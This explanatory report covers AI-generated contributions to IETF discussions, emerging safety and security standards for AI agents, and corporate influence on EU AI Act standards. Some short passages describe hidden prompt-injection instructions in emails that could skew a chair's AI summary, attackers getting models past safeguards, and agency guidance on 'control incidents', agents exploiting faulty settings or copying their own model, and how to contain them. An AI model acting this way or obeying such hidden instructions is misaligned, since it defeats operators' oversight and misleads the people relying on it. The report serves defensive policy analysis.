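Subject matter affects the scores too. The 14 drafts on secure collaboration among AI agents had the highest median, 56%, and the 13 drafts on a compact data format had the lowest, 12%. Jiménez attributes the ranking to the subjects themselves, not to heavier use of AI by people who write about agents, because papers about abstract frameworks read more like machine prose than papers that specify the order of bytes.

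Nottingham and Jiménez could both be right. Jiménez studied drafts, while many of the complaints are about email. A few groups could also be badly affected without it showing in an average across the whole IETF. And a good editor can remove the signs of machine writing from a draft without fixing its ideas.

The IETF's totals don't settle the matter either. People submitted 3,274 drafts in 2025, or about 24 per active working group, compared with one and a half published documents per group. Many drafts never reach a group, however. IETF mailing lists also received 143,903 messages, or nearly 400 a day, from 4,457 people.

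The IETF (2026) counted 733 new drafts and 53 published documents from 1 November 2025 to 14 March 2026. The 733 can't be compared directly with the 2025 total, which counts each draft once regardless of how many versions were posted, but doesn't show how many drafts were new that year. A third of the 733, or 246 drafts, arrived in the four weeks before the March meeting, at nearly twice the daily rate of the preceding months. People have always rushed to submit before a meeting, so the surge isn't evidence of AI use, but it does mean that extra drafts are likely to arrive when reviewers are busiest.

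The activity report doesn't sort drafts by subject, so it gives no figure for drafts about AI agents. Interest in agents is clearly strong, though, since three of the five exploratory sessions the IETF chair listed for the July meeting were about them. Those sessions covered how to find agents, how they should communicate, and how several of them can work together securely.

### Clumsiness or campaign?

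Levine (2026), a long-standing IETF participant, suspected that many senders of AI text think what they are doing is fine, but he didn't accept that as an excuse. Dorn's apology fits that description. In the Credentials group, Nikos Fotiou, quoted in Karp (2026), blamed a few "perfectly identifiable individuals" who had always promoted themselves on the list and had now found a tool that made it easier. Levine also mentioned employers who pay a bonus for publishing an RFC. At such a company, several engineers might each submit weak drafts without any plan to influence a particular standard.

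None of this counts as coordinated volume, which requires a single interest behind the messages. Only the AFRINIC participants alleged that, and their evidence is weak. People from outside the industry are allowed to take part in AFRINIC's discussions, as Alston himself agreed, and a thin LinkedIn profile doesn't show that somebody sent the person. Similar wording doesn't show coordination either if the writers all used the same chatbot.

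Earlier campaigns left better evidence because they had to recruit people, who could talk. Microsoft's Swedish office wrote a memo to its partners, and the steel companies paid for 230 memberships and registrations. On a free mailing list, one person with a language model and a supply of email addresses could write as a hundred people without recruiting anyone. No case described here proves that somebody has done this, but the absence of a leaked memo is now weaker evidence that comments are independent.

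A language model can also get around one of the better defences against comment floods, which is grouping duplicates. The hundred or so messages in the 2009 patent campaign were nearly identical, so a chair could answer them together. Removing duplicates cut the comments on Office Open XML by about 70%. A model can reword the same complaint a hundred times, though chairs can still group the copies by meaning, perhaps with a model's help. A hundred comments that each allege a different fault are harder to deal with, because under Resnick's account of rough consensus each one needs an answer.

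Suppose the door-lock committee receives a hundred such comments and spends 15 minutes checking each, or 25 hours in total. If ten of them are right, that is two and a half hours per real fault, which is time well spent for a safer lock. If only one is right, finding that fault takes all 25 hours. Hilliard (2026) argued that a 10% hit rate is acceptable when testing a computer system for weaknesses, since one success is enough, but not when writing a specification or contributing to a group's discussion. He is surely right about specifications, where the other 90% would be errors. But review comments are closer to the security test than he allowed, provided somebody has time to check them.

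### The case for AI help

In the IETF's 2025 survey, 76.5% of respondents came from Europe or North America, 11.2% from Asia, 3.2% from Africa and 3.1% from Latin America. Travel costs and employers' priorities explain some of that gap, but the IETF also works in English, and arguing about a protocol in a second language is tiring.

Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, takes part in several IETF working groups. He describes how he uses AI for this in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*, a draft he wrote with Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin (Farrell and Feng, 2026). An assistant first picks out messages that may need a reply. Feng reads the originals and decides what he thinks, sometimes asking the model for the strongest argument against his view. The model then drafts his reply in English. He checks whether it says what he meant, often sends it back for several revisions,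 and posts the final version himself.

One fault he looks for is false balance. The drafts tend to hedge between positions when he has already chosen one. Readers of the finished message wouldn't notice the mismatch, but it could mislead a chair who is trying to find out whether anyone objects.

Farrell wrote the other half from a reader's point of view, without using AI. The two began working together after a reader dismissed an AI-assisted message on an IETF list as machine output and stopped engaging with it. Farrell finds that people who rely on AI rarely ask what someone else meant, perhaps because the model picks one interpretation and treats it as certain. He also complains that some replies arrive faster than a person could have written them. In his view, readers who can't tell whether a person is behind an argument have good reason to treat it as spam, though he accepts that this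 won't work once most people use such tools.

A message can therefore look like spam and still be a real engineer's considered view. A filter that judged prose style would be especially unfair, because it would catch both people who write their own imperfect English and people who use AI to improve it. In the Credentials group, Adrian Gropper objected to any restriction on his tools if he took full responsibility for what he posted. That is reasonable for someone who has read and understood his own message, but the senders who cause most of the trouble often have not.

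AI can also save readers' time. Nottingham has built ietf-llm, a tool that lets a model search the IETF's drafts, mailing lists and meeting records. A newcomer could use it to check whether a group has already considered an objection before raising it. He has also written instructions for AI assistants to follow when helping people take part. Under these instructions, the assistant may draft a message, but a person has to send it and be able to defend it. The assistant should not invent citations or pile on messages of support.

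Relying on models to do the reading also has risks. Nottingham worries that people increasingly see proposals, and even a group's consensus, only through a model's summary. Farrell and Feng warn that someone could hide instructions to AI tools in a part of an email that human readers never see. A chair who used a model to summarize a flood of emails might then read a summary that one of the senders had manipulated.

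### Disclosure, moderation and caps

Many participants in the February thread wanted authors to disclose AI use. Brian Carpenter suggested two tick-boxes on the submission form, where authors would state whether AI had helped produce the draft and whether they had checked its output. Li Cheng of Huawei agreed in *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* (2026), saying he disliked reading AI-generated documents that nobody had checked.

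Levine expected the people with the worst drafts to lie, either because their English was too poor to follow the rule or because they had a bonus at stake. He still thought the IETF could ask, as long as it planned for people who didn't comply. Christian Hopps asked how the answer would be used. If people used it to filter out unchecked drafts, an author careless enough to submit one would hardly admit it. He pointed to FRR, an open-source routing project, which had recently decided that AI use shouldn't affect whether it accepts code, because somebody reviews every change anyway. That makes sense for a project with enough reviewers, but a group flooded with submissions runs out of them.

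Disclosure is still useful when authors are honest. It let Wilton's reviewers know what kind of mistakes to look for, and it showed Dorn's readers where his essay came from. But if nearly everyone ticks the box, people will stop noticing it. One participant in Farrell and Feng's discussion predicted this, comparing disclosure to cookie banners.

W3C's Advisory Board instead leaves the choice of tools to individuals, who remain responsible for their output. Its *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*, published in March 2026, recommends models for writing demonstrations and tests, finding gaps in a specification and thinking of names. The risks it lists include subtle errors, leaks of confidential material, and "second-hand burdening", the extra work that long automated arguments create for other people. An AI sceptic and an enthusiast wrote the note together, according to W3C's *Advisory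 Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*, and it is fair to both views. The board endorsed it, but W3C and its members did not, and the Credentials group was arguing about AI text less than a month after it was published.

RFC 9945, published in February 2026, gives the IETF new general rules for moderating discussions. At the July plenary, IETF chair Roman Danyliw introduced six volunteers who will write the detailed procedures. The community will then comment on the procedures, and the steering group must approve them before they take effect. Moderators can deal with a sender who floods a list, but it is less clear what they should do about polite messages that have no substance. In July, Nottingham was still asking whether it is disruptive to point a model at a list and let it argue on its own. He also asked whether it might be harassment, or at least unprofessional,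 to tell other participants that you are ignoring them because you believe they are autonomous models.

Moderation can look like taking sides when a decision is close. By July, the steering group had received an appeal under RFC 9945 about the moderation of Bernstein during a working group's last call. His dispute with the TLS group's chairs began without AI. Dhlamini's suggestion of one rule for flooding, whatever the sender's opinion or tools, seems the safest basis for the moderators' procedures.

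Limits on quantity have the same advantage. In the Credentials group, Moses Ma proposed capping each person's contributions per cycle, keeping each message to one idea, and letting chairs condense long ones. 3GPP's caps work because it knows which company each paper comes from. On an open list, a capped sender can create another address within seconds, as Kyle Den Hartog pointed out in the same discussion. He doubted that digital identity credentials would help, because users can hand them to an AI agent and because other online systems that check identity have had trouble with people paying to use someone else's.

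Some communities have become less open. Levine reported that the preprint server arXiv was overwhelmed with poor AI-written manuscripts and, in some categories, accepted papers only from people who had submitted good ones before or were recommended by someone who had. The IETF could protect its reviewers the same way, but it would turn away the newcomers whom translation tools might bring in.

Nottingham suggested the less drastic change of setting drafts aside until a group has agreed on the problem it wants to solve. Most failed drafts seem to fail when a group decides whether to adopt them, according to preliminary results that Marcelo Santos planned to present to the IRTF's *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group* that July. A check before that decision would therefore come at the right point. A group can read a one-page problem description much faster than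 a forty-page protocol, and it doesn't need to know who or what wrote the page. A model can write the page too, but the people who want the work done still have to answer questions about it.

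## Who is writing safety standards for AI agents, and how do they decide?

Much of the current standards work on AI agents concerns how agents exchange messages or prove who they work for. Less of it covers limits on what agents may do, how people should supervise them, or how to respond when they go wrong. Three US government agencies, which don't work by consensus, published detailed advice on those questions in October 2026. The consensus bodies have so far produced more on communication, security and management.

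### Three kinds of agent standard

Interoperability standards help AI agents find and use other services. For example, if a landlord's AI agent manages the phone-operated locks in a block of flats and a plumber needs to get in, the agent has to find the lock maker's service and ask for a temporary key in a format the service accepts. The *ARD Specification*, a protocol for finding agents and tools, defines a search request that a client sends to an address ending in "/search". It also defines two optional requests, for exploring and listing entries.

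The lock maker's service then has to check that the landlord authorised the request, which is a matter for security standards. An agent that uses the landlord's password can do everything the landlord can, and the service's records will attribute its actions to the landlord. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post, two of the agency's identity specialists argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system operating them. A security standard could require a credential that works only for the front door and expires on Tuesday evening.

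Even with a valid credential, the agent can do harm. When a tenant reports a lost phone, it might cancel every key in the building at midnight. Safety standards address the agent's behaviour through limits on its actions, human oversight, testing and incident reporting. Here, a standard could require a person to approve any change that affects more than one flat. In a real example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity and infrastructure agency), advises developers to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" when they detect an incident or a near miss.

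The categories overlap. Narrow permissions keep out thieves and limit the damage from an agent's own mistakes. Some interoperability protocols also contain security advice. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside data and tools, has a function that lets an agent ask its user for more information. Its specification includes a warning to developers not to use that function for sensitive details.

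NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish safety from security by who caused the action. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee it. An agent that locks out tenants without being told to has caused a control incident, but if it does so because a thief hid instructions in an email, the agencies count the action as instructed. An incident can involve both safety and security, such as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being instructed to.

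### NIST's initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards and the United States lead in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source agent protocols that developer communities write and maintain
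- research on agent security and identity

The initiative's stated aims include security, wide adoption of agents and US dominance in the technology. Its research covers how to authenticate agents, as well as security tests that could help consumers compare products, according to NIST (2026).

Anyone may comment to NIST free of charge, but the agency's staff decide what to publish and don't need agreement to do so. NIST has no members or ballot, and the government pays for the work.

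The centre opened its consultation in January with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which closed on 9 March. It also planned listening sessions from April on what was keeping particular industries from adopting AI. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) took comments until 2 April on a concept paper, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

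*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary from the think tank Technology Policy Institute, reports more than 80 substantive responses to the January request. The document numbers in its links go up to 532, so NIST probably received several hundred comments. Most of the respondents it lists are companies and trade associations, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The rest include university researchers, think tanks, the California Privacy Protection Agency and the Japanese national body for SC 42, ISO's AI committee.

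Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Several companies also wanted at least one control outside the model, because attackers can often get a model to ignore its own safeguards. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't prescribe particular methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance designed around the largest companies could exclude small ones.

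Researchers from Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, which today's agents are not. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about ten times a day at 99.9%, but about once every ten days at 99.999%.

NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that existing cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

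Several respondents also wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without anyone checking. But asking for more approvals doesn't always improve oversight. If the agent asks the landlord to approve every key, the landlord may start clicking "allow" without reading. In its August post, NIST compared this problem to an attack in which a criminal sends so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. One possible remedy is to have the user approve a plan of actions in advance.

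### The October practices

The *Key Practices* are the initiative's clearest step from security into safety. By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's campaign to get people to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI". The new document uses "SI agent" to mean an AI agent.

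The ten practices are voluntary and cover five stages of handling an incident: preparation, detection, response, recovery, and reporting to the people affected, the government and the public. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but some of the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

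Some of the advice is specific. Where possible, developers should limit an agent's network access to an approved list and route its traffic through a monitored gateway. The landlord's agent, for example, could then reach the lock maker's service but not the rest of the internet. Developers should restrict communication between agents to intended channels and watch for ways an agent could copy the model that runs it. They should expect agents to often find and exploit faulty settings. They should run drills and test their controls before relying on them.

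Other parts leave more to the developer. The line about stopping an agent sets no time limit. The agencies tell developers to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores as an area for future work. An auditor would need a time limit and a common scale to judge whether two developers had met the same standard.

The October text does fill one gap that respondents had identified. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm, and the new definition of a control incident covers those cases.

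NIST has continued with both subjects. In late October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on agent identity. A month later, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on a draft about testing "uplift", meaning how much AI increases what a person can do. Such tests matter for safety because the added ability may be dangerous.

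In September, technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, according to *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). The framework is an agreement among companies and the White House, not the product of a standards body.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Companies wrote the best-known agent protocols and later handed them to a shared organisation. Anthropic created MCP, and Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents on different platforms exchange information and tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts both.

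The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, most of which help agents and software work together. They include AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and Agent Router, which manages how applications reach models and tools. The project most closely related to safety is OpenSandbox, a software platform for running AI applications in a closed-off environment. Developers could use it to contain an agent, but it doesn't set a rule requiring them to.

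Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the organisation in December 2025. Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft joined them as top-tier members. The organisation has a technical committee and a governing board, which decides on the budget and new projects. Each project's maintainers, who review and accept changes, control its technical content, so someone who wants to change MCP has to persuade its maintainers, not the board.

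Member companies fund the foundation through annual fees. In Linux Foundation projects, each company in the most expensive tier usually appoints a board member, while companies in cheaper tiers share a few elected seats. Anyone may propose a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, but the foundation's website directs people who want to join a working group to its membership page.

Not all participants are technology companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to a working group there on agent governance.

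### The IETF and W3C

Several security standards that NIST recommends for agents come from the IETF. One of them, OAuth 2.0, lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. One extension lets the app ask for much narrower permission, such as access to a single file. Another requires the sender to prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief can't use a stolen access token without that key. IETF participants are also working on ways to keep the original limits in place when one agent passes a task to another.

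Two newer IETF working groups deal with automated visitors to websites. According to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), the AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, for example to train a model. It does not aim to enforce those preferences or check whether anyone respects them. The Web Bot Auth group is working on cryptographic proof of which program is visiting a site. A newspaper could use both to identify a visiting agent and tell it not to train on an article, but neither would stop an agent that ignored the request.

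July's three exploratory sessions on agents, and the many Internet-Drafts on the subject, may lead to more IETF working groups, but they aren't standards.

W3C's work on agents began mostly in community groups, which can develop proposals but not standards. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group is studying how agents can find, identify and communicate with one another on the web. The Web Machine Learning Community Group developed WebMCP, which lets a web page offer functions directly to an agent. For example, a railway's site could offer a "book ticket" function so that the agent wouldn't have to work out which buttons to press. Flanagan found less direct duplication between W3C's AI work and the IETF's than people might expect.

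The OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for signing in to online services, also works on agent identity. Its AI identity group includes people from technology companies, banks and security vendors, as well as independent researchers (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The group's work, like most of the IETF's, helps a service find out who an agent represents but doesn't help it judge whether the agent's next action is wise.

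### SC 42 and ETSI

SC 42 writes international AI standards for ISO and the IEC, and countries vote on them as they did on Office Open XML. Several respondents to NIST cited its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assessing risks and assigning responsibilities, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them. A company that runs agents can follow the standard, but it doesn't specify which actions an agent may take without approval. A commenter on NIST's August post wrote that ISO and others were also working on standards for "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. The commenter named no project, so the comment is weak evidence of how far that work has got.

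ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in 2025 and then developed them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements are mostly about security, but one principle concerns human responsibility for AI systems. They apply to AI systems in general, including agents, regardless of whether a system acts by itself.

Companies and other organisations join ETSI directly and pay fees based on their size. Members develop the technical text, and Europe's national standards bodies vote on whether it becomes a European standard. JTC 21, a committee separate from ETSI, is preparing harmonised European standards for the EU's AI Act.

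### How a voluntary text can become binding

None of the texts on agents described here is compulsory in itself, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's standards to become hard to avoid. Courts may use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care, government buyers may write them into contracts, and insurers may ask about them before offering cover.

Suppose the landlord's AI agent locks out a tenant, who then sues. The tenant's lawyer could cite the October practices and ask why the landlord had no quick way to stop the agent. The landlord could reply that the practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The tenant might still persuade the court that a careful landlord would have been able to stop the agent quickly.

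Banks may feel the effect sooner, because regulators supervise them closely. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take part early, before agent standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. This is a forecast, as is Wallsten and Oh Lam's argument, but both are plausible because contracts and regulations often refer to older technical standards.

The other texts could gain force in different ways:

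- A customer could make certification to ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of a contract.
- A US agency that needs an agent protocol could adopt one from a consensus body, since federal policy already favours such standards. NIST's own guidance wouldn't qualify as a consensus standard, but the agency could still require a supplier to follow it.
- A company could require its suppliers to support MCP, even though no standards body has approved it.
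- JTC 21's standards will carry a harmonised standard's presumption of compliance once they are complete and the European Commission has accepted them. This is the most direct legal effect of any in the list.

Congress could also give a US regulator power to set binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major federal proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law by 4 December.

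### The venues in December 2026

| Venue | Main work relevant to agents | Kind | Who may take part | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Advice on agent identity; ten practices for incidents | Security and safety | Anyone may comment | NIST staff, sometimes with other agencies | The US government |
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP, A2A and eight other projects | Mostly interoperability | Anyone may propose a project; working groups recruit through membership | The board on money and new projects; maintainers on technical content | Member companies |
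| IETF | OAuth and its extensions; Web Bot Auth; AI Preferences | Interoperability and security | Anyone | Chairs judge rough consensus; the steering group approves | Participants and their employers, sponsors and the Internet Society |
| W3C | WebMCP and other community group proposals | Mostly interoperability | Anyone in community groups; members and invited experts in working groups | The group's chair, then W3C's approval process | Mainly members |
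| SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI risks | Experts whom national bodies appoint | National bodies, by ballot | National bodies and experts' employers |
| ETSI | Baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI | Mostly security | Member organisations | Members on the text; national bodies on European standards | Mainly members, through fees that depend on size |

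## How much influence do companies have over the EU's AI Act standards?

By the best available count, companies hold more seats than any other group on the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. They can also afford to send experts to more meetings in more countries. But in the dispute outsiders know most about, large technology companies failed to persuade the committee to reuse an international standard they had helped write.

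### From a request to a legal presumption

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The Act leaves much of the detail to standards. For example, a provider has to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't specify how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable.

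The European Commission formally requests harmonised standards from the European standards organisations. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission revised it in 2025 to fit the final Act. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

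Experts write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make strategic decisions and vote on the drafts after each country's "mirror committee" agrees on a position. A finished draft goes to a public Enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body, and then normally to a Formal Vote of the national bodies. The Commission reviews the published standard against the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings the presumption of conformity only after it is listed.

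Without a harmonised standard, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to work out for itself what the Act means by suitable data or adequate oversight, and a regulator may disagree. If the company follows a harmonised standard, the regulator has to show that this wasn't enough. A clear standard is even more useful because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products. Compliance also costs less if the standard resembles what the company already does.

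The presumption doesn't prove that the software is fair. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, said a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system. He also said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company with an internal policy ready to submit can set the framework everyone else works from.

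### Who sits on the committee?

Shrishak was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the group tried to find out who belonged to JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The group's researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added a few from other online sources, and interviewed more than ten people active in the field. They identified 143 members.

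| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Another four worked for Huawei. American technology giants did not outnumber the other members, so the study's claim that they dominate depends on its interviews, many of which were anonymous.

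The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the study's list left out 57 of them, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%. Consultants may be overrepresented on the list because they have more to gain than civil servants from advertising committee work on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete but saw no reason to expect a bias.

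JTC 21 launched its own survey in March 2025 and got a different result. Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. But in January 2025 the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

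The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If seven of the study's 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the business share would have fallen below half. The Commission's reply doesn't give a response rate or define "independent", and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. A consultant may well be independent, but consultants on JTC 21 don't have to say publicly who pays them.

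### Influence through national delegations

A large company can join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. It can then take part in several mirror committees, each of which helps to decide its country's vote. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, but can argue for it with more or less conviction.

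Some national bodies do publish their membership lists. In the French mirror committee, more than half of the members came from industry and 4% from civil society. In the British one, two of the 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch list had 52 members, 30 of them from industry, and included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations.

These lists probably understate the advantage of companies that can pay for people's time. An officer of one national committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, who those five work for matters much more than whether companies hold 45% or 55% of the seats.

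One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions at the same moment, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". If the story is accurate, this was coordinated volume. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case under her own name, in which one company's expert defended a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation. Colleagues often agree, and nothing forbids them from saying so. But speakers in JTC 21 meetings are introduced only by name and country, so other participants may not know that two of them share an employer.

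Even the Commission can't easily check the experts' affiliations. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but no other affiliation. IEEE's 802.20 group, by contrast, made its members disclose theirs.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the committee to follow the same conflict-of-interest and transparency rules as the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and so much of the expertise the committee needs. That is a good argument against banning people with a conflict of interest, but not against asking them to name their employer, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's objection to disclosure was weaker. It said somebody would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

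The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness from the standards bodies.

### A seat without a vote

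EU law gives four organisations a formal place in European standards work. They are known as Annex III organisations, after the part of the 2012 regulation that defines them. They may join the technical discussions and receive EU money, but they have no vote. The sums below are their average yearly grants for all standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
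|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

An organisation without a vote can still achieve a lot in a working group that decides by consensus. It can propose text and object to other proposals, and if it chairs the group, it has a say in when the group has reached agreement. Small Business Standards has one of the most useful positions on the committee, though it also represents companies. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts' protection of fundamental rights. Dornier was waiting to see whether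 those improvements would remain after the national votes.

Taking part is hard in practice. One non-profit expert waited nine months to get access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting her members' comments while attending meetings was a full-time job. JTC 21 also borrows from SC 42, ISO's AI committee, so anyone who wants to influence a text at both levels needs twice the staff. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part in SC 42.

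Several efforts to widen participation have followed. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a project under the Commission's forum on standards that tried to explain the AI drafts to outsiders and involve more of them. But the regulation only calls for appropriate representation, without a numerical target like ANSI's one-third for safety committees. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) had already argued for stronger rules. By early October 2026 the Commission had proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one, and the industry group OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

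### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest evidence about influence comes from the quality management standard. SC 42 had already published an AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, edited by a Microsoft employee who also became the editor of JTC 21's quality management text. An expert who sat on both committees said American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard.

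Those who favoured international standards had a reasonable case. A company that sells worldwide would rather follow one standard than two, and agreements between the European and international standards bodies give priority to international texts that meet European needs. By June 2025, JTC 21 listed 11 published European documents on AI, most of them adopted from ISO and the IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025).

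The problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with risks to an organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition of risk, the maker of the hiring tool could weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting applicants against its own profits, which the Act doesn't allow. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, added that the international standard covered an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products.

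JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through the international text line by line and departing from it where necessary. The Commission also ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. Despite their numbers and their editor, the companies could not overcome a specific objection that the Commission shared. They may still have shaped the parts of the international text that JTC 21 kept. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

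### Late drafts and a shortcut

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The quality management draft, which was ahead of the others, reached the Enquiry stage on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.

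Earlier that month, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC had adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft did well in its Enquiry, it would skip the Formal Vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

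The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN-CENELEC replied that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone and that JTC 21 had the widest participation in the history of European AI standards. That doesn't fully answer the critics, because experts who are already active are likely to come from organisations that can pay for their time. A small group of them may therefore be less balanced than the committee it serves.

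Skipping the Formal Vote also limits what a comment can achieve. For example, ANEC might point out during an Enquiry that a draft would let an untrained clerk count as human oversight. If the national bodies approve the draft anyway and it skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with the comment in the next edition. This would prevent a flood of comments from delaying the first edition, but it also means that a correct objection might not improve that edition. The remaining safeguard would be the Commission, which could refuse to list the standard.

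The Act's timetable moved too. High-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers amended the Act that year, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). There was a practical case for more time. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) drew on interviews with 23 organisations and concluded that companies needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Kilian runs an AI testing company and Jäck works for a venture capital firm's policy institute, so both had an interest in later deadlines. But the paper also criticised unequal influence on the committees as a problem for start-ups.

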